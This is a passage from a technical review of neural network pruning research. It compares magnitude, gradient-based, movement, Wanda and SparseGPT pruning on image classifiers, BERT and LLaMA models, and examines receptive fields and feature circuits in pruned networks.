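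SNIP's masks therefore contain information about the inputs, which helps explain why Lee and colleagues could recognize digits in the surviving first-layer connections. But when Frankle and colleagues shuffled the masks in their classifiers, they destroyed such patterns without reducing accuracy. A connection's survival before training is thus poor evidence that the trained network needs it, even when the surviving connections form a meaningful picture.

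Pham and colleagues draw a conclusion more favorable to SNIP. They calculate an upper bound on the error for new examples and find that, at high sparsity, the part that depends on the mask is much smaller for SNIP than for random pruning. They suggest this explains SNIP's better accuracy. However, their masks concern connections within layers, whereas the shuffling tests suggest that SNIP beats random pruning because of the share of weights it keeps in each layer. The tests are stronger evidence for the classifiers they cover because they measured accuracy directly.

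The two findings may apply to different networks. The shuffled classifiers were convolutional, so each weight in their first layer is applied to every part of the image. In a fully connected digit classifier, some inputs are border pixels that are almost always blank. SNIP gives connections from a blank pixel a score of zero, while a shuffled mask would keep some of them, so choosing particular connections should matter more in this kind of network.

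### Masks found during and after training

Shuffling has the opposite effect on masks found by magnitude pruning after training. Frankle and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy, as did keeping the mask but retraining from new random weights. Weight size at the end of training therefore indicates which individual connections to keep, and the usefulness of those connections depends on the values they are retrained from.

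To find out when pruning scores begin to identify particular connections, researchers pruned networks at different points in training and then trained them again for the full schedule. With later pruning, magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow gave higher accuracy, and their masks became more sensitive to shuffling. Random pruning gave the same accuracy regardless of when it was done, so the extra training alone did not explain the improvement. The failure to identify particular connections therefore comes from scoring untrained networks, and it affects both magnitude and gradient scores.

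A good pruning mask can work long before weight magnitudes can identify it. Frankle and colleagues took the magnitude mask from the end of training, applied it to the weights from an early step, such as step 1,000 for ResNet-20, and trained the pruned network from there. Magnitude pruning during training did not match the resulting accuracy until step 25,000 of about 63,000 for ResNet-20 and step 36,000 of about 78,000 for ResNet-18. Minegishi and colleagues similarly found that magnitude masks for modular addition became useful only after the network had learned enough.

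Removing weights gradually lets a method use this later information without a second round of training. In *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest remaining weights after each epoch, increasing sparsity linearly and never restoring a removed weight. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its unpruned accuracy at sparsities from 70% to 85%. A VGG network reached 93.13% accuracy at 97% sparsity, compared with about 92.0% for SNIP.

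Qureshi and colleagues took the figures for other methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. They report a lead of 1.1 percentage points over SNIP, but when Frankle and colleagues repeated the SNIP experiments, retuning alone raised the accuracy of the unpruned VGG network by 1.9 points. Better training could therefore account for the whole lead. The same problem affects their comparison with iterative magnitude pruning, where they report 95.12% against a published 90.5% for ResNet-18 at 72.9% sparsity. Both methods rank weights by size, so the 4.6-point gap must come from the pruning schedule, the training or differences between the networks.

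## Pretrained language models

When a network is trained from scratch for a single task, the sizes of its weights reflect that task. Language models usually first learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge collection of text (pretraining), then continue training on a much smaller set of examples of one task (fine-tuning). If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, their sizes mostly reflect the pretraining task.

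### What a weight's size records

Suppose pretraining leaves a weight of 1 on an input that is often active in general text but always 0 in the examples for the new task. The weight's gradient and curvature on the new task are zero, so fine-tuning leaves it at 1, although removing it would not change the loss on that task. Weight decay would shrink it eventually, but with a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00005, 10,000 steps shrink it by only 0.5%.

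Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, measured how much fine-tuning changes the ranking of weights by absolute value. They fine-tuned BERT on five English tasks and compared each weight's rank before and after. A weight that went from position 59 out of 100 to position 63 counted as having moved 4%. The average movement was between 0.8% and 4.1%, depending on the task and the learning rate, and the largest weights moved least. Magnitude pruning therefore removed nearly the same weights whether it was done before or after fine-tuning, with masks that differed by less than 6%.

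The ranking settled within one epoch, and fine-tuning for longer, up to 12 epochs, before removing 60% of the weights did not improve accuracy. At that sparsity, average accuracy on the five tasks was 85.6% whether pruning came before or after fine-tuning.

A weight's magnitude was still a useful guide to whether it could be removed, because the tasks use much of what the model learned in pretraining. Removing the smallest 40% of weights lowered average accuracy from 87.2% to 86.7%. At 60% sparsity, random pruning gave 75.6% accuracy, ten points lower than magnitude pruning.

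### Movement pruning on BERT

Sanh and colleagues tested movement pruning, which favors weights that fine-tuning pushes away from zero, on the roughly 84 million weights in BERT's transformer layers. They used three tasks: finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and spotting duplicate questions (QQP). For each task, they trained with every method for the same number of steps, and the magnitude baseline also pruned gradually during fine-tuning.

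For SQuAD, the table gives F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. It gives accuracy for the other two tasks. Each cell shows the result with 10% of the weights left, then with 3%.

| Method | SQuAD | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 88.1 | 84.5 | 91.4 |
| Magnitude | 78.5, then 54.5 | 77.8, then 68.9 | 78.8, then 72.1 |
| L0 regularization | 80.0, then 73.3 | 77.9, then 75.1 | 87.5, then 86.5 |
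| Movement | 81.7, then 76.3 | 79.3, then 76.1 | 89.1, then 85.6 |
| Soft movement | 81.5, then 79.9 | 80.7, then 79.0 | 90.5, then 89.3 |

With more than 70% of the weights left, magnitude pruning did better than all the other methods and lost little or no performance, while movement pruning lost performance quickly. A likely reason is that movement pruning may remove a large weight early because fine-tuning shrank it slightly, even if it still holds something useful from pretraining. Magnitude pruning first removes weights that are already close to zero. With only 3% of the weights left, either method has to discard most of what the model learned in pretraining, so keeping what the task needs probably matters more.

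In a matrix that Sanh and colleagues examined, magnitude pruning left two clusters of weights, one positive and one negative, with a gap around zero. Movement pruning left a smooth spread missing only values very close to zero. It kept some small weights and removed some large ones.

The methods also differed in which layers they pruned most. When Sanh and colleagues ranked weights across the whole network and kept 10%, magnitude pruning removed similar shares from every layer. Movement pruning and L0 regularization kept many more weights in the lowest layers and removed most of those in the highest. The movement-pruned model suggests that the task depends mainly on the early layers. The even spread under magnitude pruning is probably weak evidence that the task uses all layers about equally, since Gordon and colleagues found that BERT's weight matrices have similar distributions of values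 to begin with.

### A better-tuned magnitude baseline

Much of movement pruning's lead came from how the magnitude baseline was trained. In *GMP*, Kurtic and Alistarh (2022) kept the magnitude score but changed the training. They pruned a large share of the weights in the first step, which left more time to recover from the harder pruning steps later, and repeated BERT's standard two-epoch learning-rate schedule five times. They also changed the settings for distillation, which trains the pruned model to imitate the outputs of the unpruned one. The table compares results at 97% sparsity after ten epochs, all with distillation.

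| Task | Magnitude, original baseline | Magnitude, retuned | Soft movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 59.6 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| MNLI | 69.4 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| QQP | 72.4 | 89.7 | 89.1 |

On SQuAD, retuning reduced the gap from 22.7 points to 1. At 90% sparsity, the retuned magnitude method beat soft movement pruning on all three tasks. *How to Prune Your Language Model* (2023) likewise attributes magnitude pruning's poor reputation on BERT mainly to badly designed schedules for pruning and fine-tuning.

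Kurtic and Alistarh warn against concluding that magnitude is the better score, because other methods could benefit from the same changes. They confirmed this for *The Optimal BERT Surgeon*, whose SQuAD result at 97% sparsity rose from 86.0 to 86.6 after 30 epochs, compared with 85.4 for magnitude. They did not retune movement pruning, so how far it could outperform magnitude is unknown.

The retuned results show that BERT can learn these tasks well with the weights that magnitude pruning keeps, but not that the fine-tuned model relied on those weights before pruning. Pretraining largely fixed the ranking used for the first large cut, and the surviving weights can take on new roles during the several epochs of training that follow.

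### Scoring weights without retraining

Retraining models with billions of weights is expensive, so two widely used methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, prune them using only a small sample of text. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, explain that both methods work through the model layer by layer and try to keep each layer's outputs close to the original ones. SparseGPT does this with the layer-wise form of Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS). If X holds the layer's inputs on the sample text, the Hessian for each neuron is XXᵀ up to a constant, and the score is proportional to

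wₖ²/[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ₖₖ

According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), SparseGPT can remove 50–60% of the weights of a model with 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours, with little increase in the model's prediction error.

Unlike SparseGPT, Wanda does not adjust the surviving weights. Its score is

|wₖ| × ‖xₖ‖

where ‖xₖ‖ is the square root of the sum of input k's squared values over the sample. Squaring the score gives wₖ² times the diagonal entry of XXᵀ. Wanda therefore ranks a neuron's weights exactly as Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) would if the loss were the error in the layer's output. It compares only weights that feed the same neuron and removes the same share from each neuron.

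In the earlier neuron with weights 0.5, 1 and 1, the average squared inputs were 16, 1 and 2. Wanda's scores are proportional to 2, 1 and 1.41, so it removes w₂, as OBD does. Full OBS instead removes w₃ and raises w₁.

To save computation, SparseGPT goes through the inputs in a fixed order and adjusts only the weights on later inputs, so it can make another choice. If w₃ comes last, no other weight can compensate for its removal, and its score rises from 0.21875 to 1. SparseGPT then removes w₁, as magnitude pruning does, but also raises w₃ from 1 to 2.25. It would remove w₃ if the inputs were in reverse order.

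*Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik and colleagues, 2026) describes Wanda's score as adapting magnitude to the model's input data. This matters in large language models because a few of their internal features take far larger values than the rest, much as x₃ does in the cancelling network. Magnitude pruning can therefore fail even on a model that has not been fine-tuned for a new task.

### Current results on large models

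Researchers usually compare pruned language models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports these perplexities on Wikipedia text after removing half the weights without retraining:

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
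|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 5.68 | 17.26 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 5.09 | 20.14 | 6.15 | 6.21 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 4.10 | 7.55 | 5.25 | 5.32 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 5.47 | 16.03 | 6.92 | 7.02 |

Wanda and SparseGPT did about equally well, so most of the improvement over magnitude pruning at this sparsity seems to come from accounting for the size of the inputs. Later refinements have added much less. The paper's own method, the best of the twelve compared, improved on Wanda by 0.25 to 0.48.

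Accounting for interactions between weights and adjusting the remaining weights matter more at higher sparsity. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed 70% of the weights from the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2. Its perplexity rose to about 50,000 with magnitude pruning, 77 with Wanda and 28 with SparseGPT. At 90% sparsity, all three methods reduced the model's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks from 60% to 32–33%, no better than guessing. Even the 70-billion-weight version had a perplexity of 268 when SparseGPT pruned it to 90% sparsity, compared with 3.3 without pruning.

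Magnitude pruning no longer saves much time in practice. On a single GPU, pruning the 7-billion-weight model took under 36 seconds with magnitude, about 36 seconds with Wanda and under 4 minutes with SparseGPT.

The damage from magnitude pruning varies widely between models, and a model's size does not reliably predict it. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that at 50% sparsity, LLaMA-2 had a perplexity of 14.9 with 7 billion weights, 6.4 with 13 billion and 5.0 with 70 billion. The first LLaMA with 13 billion weights did far worse, at 20.14. Across newer LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 models, perplexity after magnitude pruning ranged from about 11 to 734.

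The paper also kept each magnitude mask and corrected the remaining weights. This improved five of the nine models but made the other four worse, so this correction does not reliably make up for a poor choice of mask.

Some hardware runs faster if exactly two of every four neighboring weights are zero. Under this restriction, *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) found that the perplexity of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights rose from 5.84 to 765 with magnitude pruning, to 18.9 with Wanda and to 11.2 with SparseGPT.

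### How much retraining closes the gap

Randrianantenaina and colleagues also compared scores within the same retraining procedure. They pruned in up to 32 stages and trained adjustments to a small share of the weights between stages (about 80 million in the 7-billion-weight model). They ranked weights in three ways:

- by magnitude alone;
- by magnitude times the average absolute gradient;
- by magnitude times the absolute value of the average gradient, which is close to SNIP.

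The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text at 50% sparsity, then at 90%.

| Model | Magnitude | With average absolute gradient | With absolute average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | 6.71, then 32.64 | 6.66, then 20.98 | 9.31, then 33.22 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | 11.20, then 58.04 | 10.14, then 36.01 | 17.20, then 58.27 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 17.62, then 118.31 | 14.84, then 54.64 | 20.37, then 103.91 |

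At 50% sparsity, retraining repaired most of the damage from magnitude pruning. LLaMA-2 reached 6.71, almost level with the best score, compared with 16.03 without retraining in *AutoAssumption*. This resembles the results on image classifiers, where retraining removed most of the differences between scores. At 90% sparsity, however, a clear gap remained on all three models. Each figure comes from a single run, and training only a small share of the weights may leave damage that full retraining would repair.

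The last column shows what happens when positive and negative gradients cancel near a minimum of the loss. At 50% sparsity, the resulting score did worse than magnitude on every model, although it used more information.

### The Junk DNA experiments

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue that perplexity and average accuracy do not show what small weights do. Their hypothesis, named after DNA that biologists once thought useless, is that small pretrained weights store knowledge needed for difficult tasks, and that fine-tuning cannot restore this knowledge after pruning.

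They varied difficulty in six ways, using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA:

| What made the task harder | Test | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples for fine-tuning | Language-understanding tasks | RoBERTa-Base |
| More answer options, from two to four | Multiple-choice exam questions | Vicuna-7B |
| A longer passage containing the answer, or no passage | Trivia questions | Vicuna-7B |
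| Fewer worked examples in the prompt, from five to none | Multiple-choice exam questions | Vicuna-7B |
| A larger gap between human and model accuracy | Three commonsense and science tests | Vicuna-13B |
| Producing a fact instead of choosing an option | Factual and multiple-choice questions | Vicuna-7B |

In all six settings, removing small weights hurt the harder versions more, and the damage grew steadily with sparsity. On the exam questions, Vicuna could lose 14% of its weights without any drop in accuracy when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none.

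Yin and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the original accuracy without correcting for guessing, which may exaggerate this pattern in the second setting. Suppose a model scores 70% on questions with two options and 50% on questions with four. If pruning reduces it to guessing, its scores fall to 50% and 25%, which are relative drops of 29% and 50%, although it has lost all its ability in both cases. The missing correction cannot explain the contrast between the easiest and hardest tests in the fifth setting, because falling to guessing there would mean a relative drop of 36% on the easiest test and 31% on the hardest.

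They then examined whether fine-tuning could undo the damage, using four versions of RoBERTa:

- all weights present and free to change;
- all weights present, but the small ones frozen at their pretrained values;
- small weights removed permanently;
- small weights set to zero but free to grow back.

The two versions that kept the pretrained values did better than the two that lost them. On three easier tasks, freezing the smallest 90% of weights did not reduce performance. Keeping the small weights' values therefore mattered more than training them further.

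Gordon and colleagues had found much the same in BERT. After they set the smallest 60% of weights to zero, average accuracy was 85.7% if those weights could change during fine-tuning and 85.6% if they could not. They argue that the examples for one task contain too little information to replace what pretraining provided. The loss is "irreversible" in that sense, but the experiments do not rule out recovery with much more pretraining. At 90% sparsity, letting the zeroed weights change did raise accuracy, from 73.4% to 77.9%.

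### Small weights or lost capacity

These results show that small weights are useful, but not that magnitude pruning is especially likely to hurt performance on difficult tasks. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with SparseGPT and Wanda, which can keep small weights and remove large ones. They also found it with low-rank compression, which replaces each weight matrix with a simpler approximation and does not target small weights.

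Yin and colleagues also report that switching from magnitude to SparseGPT or Wanda tends to help easy tasks more than hard ones. This suggests that magnitude pruning is not especially harmful to hard tasks, since otherwise the switch should help those tasks most.

Quantization, which stores every weight with fewer digits, caused damage that grew less steadily with compression or task difficulty than the damage from pruning. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning is special. The difference also fits the explanation that pruning hurts models by reducing their capacity, because quantization leaves every connection in place.

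A direct test would compare magnitude pruning with random pruning at a similar average loss of accuracy. Yin and colleagues do not report this comparison, but Gordon and colleagues' results allow a rough one. Removing 70% of BERT's weights by magnitude lowered average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and removing 30% at random lowered it by 3.8. The table gives the drop for each task, in percentage points.

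| Task | Smallest 70% removed | Random 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Judging whether a review is positive (SST-2) | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Magnitude pruning and random pruning damaged the five tasks in the same order. Magnitude pruning had to remove more than twice as many weights to do comparable damage, so the small weights were less important on average than randomly chosen ones. The evidence is limited to five tasks on one model, but it gives no sign that removing small weights harms particular tasks in a way that removing other weights does not.

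Jin and colleagues provide a second test by comparing pruned models with smaller, unpruned ones. They used SparseGPT and Wanda to prune six models with up to 33 billion weights. Removing more than 30% of the weights noticeably reduced the models' ability to recall facts from pretraining, but they could still use information in the prompt after 60–70% of the weights were removed. The unpruned OPT models showed the same contrast. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion clearly hurt fact recall, but even a model with 6.7 billion weights answered questions nearly as well when the prompt contained the answer.

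A smaller model has not had its small weights pruned, so the contrast between fact recall and learning from a prompt probably comes from having fewer weights in total. Jin and colleagues suggest that storing more facts takes more weights, while a relatively small set of weights can handle many kinds of learning from a prompt.

Their results also cast doubt on difficulty as the explanation. The models could still learn a decision tree from 32 examples in the prompt at 70% sparsity, and making a related classification task much harder did not change the pattern. Whether a task relies on facts remembered from pretraining or on information in the prompt seems to matter more than its difficulty. When the right answer required following a prompt that contradicted a fact from pretraining, pruning even raised the largest OPT model's accuracy by 9.7%, perhaps by weakening its memory of that fact.

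## What the surviving connections look like

Accuracy and perplexity measure how well a pruned network performs, but researchers have to inspect the remaining connections to find out how it works. One notable success of magnitude pruning is in image networks that start with no information about which pixels are neighbors, where it leaves neurons that each take input from a small patch of the image.

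### Receptive fields in fully connected networks

A neuron's receptive field is the set of inputs that reach it. Convolutional networks have small receptive fields by design, because each filter covers only a few pixels. In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron starts with a weight for every pixel. Rearranging the pixels of all the images in the same way would not affect training, so any local pattern in the surviving weights must come from the data.

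In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) looked for patterns in the surviving connections. Their network had 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colors) and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They trained it to sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. After each round of training, they removed the smallest 30% of the remaining weights in each hidden layer, reset the others to their values from step 1,000 of the first run, and trained again. Accuracy on new images, which would be 0.1% with random guessing, rose from under 9% to over 12% by the time 1% of the weights remained.

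At that point, random pruning would leave each first-layer neuron with about 31 inputs, but magnitude pruning left some neurons with far more. When Pellegrini and Biroli deleted neurons without retraining, accuracy fell much faster if they started with the most connected ones.

Pixels that still fed the same neuron were much closer together than under random pruning, as measured by the horizontal and vertical distances between every pair, so the receptive fields were more local. Many of the most connected neurons had inputs arranged in short lines or compact patches. Across a line, the weights alternated between positive and negative, so the neuron responded to an edge in that direction. Trained convolutional networks contain very similar filters.

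Horizontal and vertical lines were the most common. When Pellegrini and Biroli rotated all the images by 20 degrees, the most common directions rotated too, which rules out the pixel grid as the cause.

The surviving inputs formed the clearest shapes in the most connected neurons. The inputs of neurons in the middle of the ranking, which had about 20 each, formed no well-defined shapes but were still closer together than expected by chance.

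Two further experiments link the patterns to what the network had learned. With less training data, pruning improved accuracy less and the receptive fields became less local. With the smallest datasets, pruning brought no improvement, and the number of inputs per neuron varied about as much as under random pruning. Pellegrini and Biroli also merged the 1,000 classes into ten groups in two ways. Meaningful groups, such as dogs or vehicles and furniture, gave an accuracy of over 36% and local receptive fields. Arbitrary groups of the same images gave at most 13%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and no local structure.

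Magnitude pruning with rewinding also produces visible structure in convolutional layers, according to *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020).

### One-shot, random and Gaussian controls

In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with two hidden layers instead of three. They removed 30% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds, reaching a sparsity of 97.2% and leaving an average of 87 inputs per first-layer neuron. They measured the width of each receptive field by fitting a bell-shaped curve to the distances between its pixels, and repeated everything on three separately trained networks.

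Random pruning to the same sparsity produced no local receptive fields. One-shot magnitude pruning produced them, but they were noisier and less local than those from ten rounds of pruning.

The one-shot mask is a better guide than the ten-round mask to what the original network had learned, because it comes from that network before any retraining. The ten-round mask describes a network that has gone through nine more rounds of training, and in Pellegrini and Biroli's experiment such networks became clearly more accurate than the original. Magnitude pruning therefore seems to have found a local structure that was already there in a blurred form, which retraining then sharpened. Using the ten-round mask to describe the original network would overestimate how local its computation was.

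In another control, Redman and colleagues replaced the photographs with artificial images drawn from a Gaussian distribution. These matched the photographs' average brightness at each pixel and correlations between pairs of pixels, but had no other structure. Neighboring pixels were still similar, but the images had no sharp edges, because an edge shows up only in relations among three or more pixels. After ten rounds of magnitude pruning, the masks had no obvious structure and the receptive fields were much wider.

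Correlation between neighboring pixels is therefore not enough to produce local receptive fields. Redman and colleagues conclude that the extra structure in real photographs is necessary. They are probably right, but the artificial images may also have been harder to classify, and Pellegrini and Biroli found, using arbitrary groups, that local structure disappears when a network learns little. Redman and colleagues did not set out to measure accuracy on the artificial images. They also acknowledge as a limitation that they estimated the correlations from only about 100 photographs per class.

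They also propose an explanation for how pruning by size leads to local receptive fields. It uses kurtosis, which measures how strongly a distribution is dominated by rare, extreme values. For a neuron's summed input h, it is

average of (h − mean)⁴ / (average of (h − mean)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron's sum is 0 for 90% of images and 1 or −1, equally often, for the rest, its kurtosis is 0.1/0.1² = 10. Edge detectors tend to have high kurtosis because most patches of a photograph contain no edge in the right place.

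Average kurtosis rose almost steadily over the ten rounds. It rose less with one-shot pruning and did not rise significantly with random pruning. Redman and colleagues also calculated how removing each first-layer weight would change its neuron's kurtosis. On average, removing the weights that magnitude pruning selected in a given round would move kurtosis further from 3 at that point. Removing weights that survived until the eighth round would have moved it closer to 3 at every earlier stage.

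Redman and colleagues take this as strong evidence that magnitude pruning increases kurtosis as much as possible in each round. On average, its choices do increase kurtosis, but testing all the alternatives is infeasible, so the averages don't show that the increase is the largest possible. The explanation is also incomplete, because the size of individual weights was not strongly linked to their effect on kurtosis.

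### Would saliency scores find the same patterns?

Redman and colleagues report that Pellegrini and Biroli also tried SNIP and the path-based score SynFlow, and that the resulting receptive fields were less local than those from magnitude pruning. The published version of Pellegrini and Biroli's paper, *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge* (2022), also concludes that iterative magnitude pruning was particularly effective at bringing out meaningful connections.

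Redman and colleagues suggest that magnitude pruning did better because it removes weights in rounds and uses what the full network learned in training. If so, the schedule could explain the difference just as well as the score, as with the masks for modular addition. A cleaner test would keep the ten rounds and change only how the weights are ranked after each one. Nobody seems to have run such a test with Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) or Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS).

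OBD may well find similar patterns. The inputs here are pixels with roughly similar ranges of values, so by an argument like that of Gorodkin and colleagues, OBD should rank the weights into one neuron in nearly the same order as magnitude does. The two criteria could still differ in how many inputs they keep for each neuron. OBS might leave sparser patches, because neighboring pixels carry much of the same information and can replace each other.

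The experiment avoids several known weaknesses of magnitude pruning because it pruned each layer separately, used inputs with a common scale, and examined which inputs each neuron keeps. The local receptive fields are good evidence that weight size is informative under these conditions, but weaker evidence that it is informative in deeper layers or for inputs with very different scales.

### Circuits for a single feature

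Someone may want to know how a network computes just one of the many features it usually computes. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) compared pruning scores for this purpose in the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. They randomly chose 60 filters in each network, from the third convolutional layer onward, and tried to find the earlier connections that produce each filter's responses.

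They removed whole kernels, the blocks of weights that each connect one filter to one filter in the next layer. They kept between 0.1% and 99% of the kernels that could affect the chosen filter. They did no fine-tuning because they wanted circuits that the network already contained.

They tested three gradient scores. Each one uses the gradient of the chosen filter's total response instead of the gradient of the loss:

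- SNIP, averaged over the weights in a kernel;
- FORCE, which removes kernels gradually and recomputes the SNIP scores along the way;
- ActGrad, which multiplies the gradient by the kernel's output instead of by its weights.

The magnitude score was the average absolute weight in the kernel, or zero if the kernel had no path to the chosen filter.

Hamblin and colleagues recorded each filter's responses to 2,000 images before and after pruning and correlated the two sets. The three gradient scores preserved the responses about equally well, and all did better than magnitude. The researchers also trained a second AlexNet with a penalty that pushed whole kernels and filters toward zero. The gradient scores still did better than magnitude there, even though weight size should be more informative when training has already shrunk many of the unnecessary weights.

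The reason is that a weight has only one size but can matter to one feature and not to another. Suppose two neurons compute h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = 2x₂, where each input is 1 or −1, and two later features combine them:

f = h₁ + 0.01h₂

g = 0.01h₁ + h₂

| Weight removed | Its size | Change in f | Change in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ to h₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| From x₂ to h₂ | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |

Pruning should remove the larger weight to preserve f and the smaller weight to preserve g. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight in both cases. Weight times gradient selects the correct weight to remove for both features, because the gradient of f with respect to the second weight passes through the connection of 0.01.

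The surviving connections can also depend on which images are used. For individual filters, Hamblin and colleagues divided the images that activate the filter into groups and found a separate, smaller circuit for each group. One filter responded to both terriers and metal. Magnitude pruning cannot separate such circuits because it ranks the weights the same way for every image.

Some of the circuits were small enough to draw in full. One filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 earlier kernels, but a circuit of just 13 of them closely reproduced its responses. Circuit sizes varied widely, and other filters lost their original behavior after much less pruning.

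Hamblin and colleagues computed the gradient scores on the same 2,000 images they used for testing, which gives those scores some advantage over magnitude. Correlation also ignores scale, so a circuit whose responses were all ten times too small would still get a perfect correlation. Neither point seems likely to explain the gradient scores' lead, which appeared in several networks and at many sparsities. The lead also fits the comparisons on image classifiers, where pruning by gradient scores did far less damage before retraining than pruning by magnitude.

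A similar result holds for features in language models. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) used cross-layer transcoders, which are replacement models that express a language model's computation as a small number of active features. They kept 200 feature activations per prompt and used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from those of the original model. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, keeping the largest activations gave a divergence of 1.32 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-2B. Selecting activations by a gradient score lowered these to 0.85 and 0.52. The score ranks activations instead of weights, but in both cases size does not show what later parts of the network do with a value.

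### More modular weights, equally large circuits

Hamblin and colleagues found small circuits inside networks that they had not otherwise changed. Zhang tested whether pruning a whole network makes its circuits smaller. Zhang mainly used DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and chose which weights to prune by magnitude or Wanda scores. Since fine-tuning after pruning also changes a network, Zhang gave a copy of the original model the same fine-tuning without pruning it.

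To measure modularity, Zhang sorted the neurons in each fully connected block into groups, with strong connections within groups and weak connections between them. The modularity gap compares the strength of the connections between groups with the average for copies of the network with the weights shuffled. A larger gap means the groups are more separate than chance would produce.

For each of 100 image classes, Zhang then looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class while every other node stayed at its average value. Zhang required each circuit to match its own model equally well, because a less accurate circuit can be smaller.

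| Measure | Original | Wanda, 70% sparsity | Wanda, 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Weights in the circuit, share of surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Size of the shared core relative to the average circuit | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

The shared core is the set of nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits. Its value, in the last row, hardly changed at 70% sparsity and rose by about 11% at 90% sparsity. It would have fallen if pruning had separated the classes.

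Fine-tuning without pruning left the modularity gap at 0.27, so the increase came from pruning. Most of the increase was due to which weights were removed. When Zhang compared the 70%-sparse network with copies that kept its mask and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

Pruning can make the weights more modular without making the circuits smaller because it removes connections but leaves all the neurons in place. If a neuron loses 70 of its 100 inputs, the 70 neurons that fed it can still affect the decision through their other connections. Zhang adds that neither score depends on which class a weight serves, so there is no reason to expect either to separate the classes.

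Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits more than twice as much as Wanda did after the same fine-tuning. This may reflect the clutter that magnitude pruning left in the modular addition networks, but the comparison rests on one pruned model per method. Zhang's intervals cover differences between classes, not between repeated runs.

Part of the growth may also come from how Zhang measured it. Pruned models are more fragile. When Zhang set a random 10% of nodes to their average values, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy and the 70%-sparse models kept about half. A fragile model may need a larger circuit to tolerate these replacements. Under a different replacement method, the circuits of a 90%-sparse model were no longer clearly larger than those of the original model. The evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them.

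Zhang's experiment with restoring removed weights also compares two ways of locating a computation. At 70% sparsity, restoring weights from a class's own circuit undid 95% of the damage from Wanda and 82% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Zhang also restored the same number of weights chosen by each of five scores computed on images of the class, one based on Wanda and four on gradients. The best results with these scores were 65% and 66%, respectively. Searching for a set of nodes that works together located the computation better than scoring weights one at a time, even with class-specific scores.

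### Training a model with few weights

Zhang's circuits came from a method that Gao and colleagues developed for language models whose weights are almost all zero throughout most of training. Training keeps connections in these models based on the size of their weights, but the method doesn't use weight size to find the circuits.

Gao and colleagues start training with all the weights present. After each AdamW step, they keep only the largest weights by magnitude and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the share they keep. This share is the same for every matrix. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero at the end. They also allow only about a quarter of the neurons to be active at once.

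Removed weights still receive gradients, so they can return. However, a removed weight starts from zero at every step, so a single update has to make it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise survive. A connection that would help only after growing for a while may therefore never return, whereas in movement pruning the score of a removed weight can build up over many steps. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably doesn't explore different masks as efficiently as it could, and that it leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

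One way to find a circuit is to give each node a trainable number and switch the node off when that number is negative. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training data. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize the loss on one simple task plus a penalty on the size of the circuit. For the on-off switches, the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth step, a technique related to the straight-through estimator in movement pruning.

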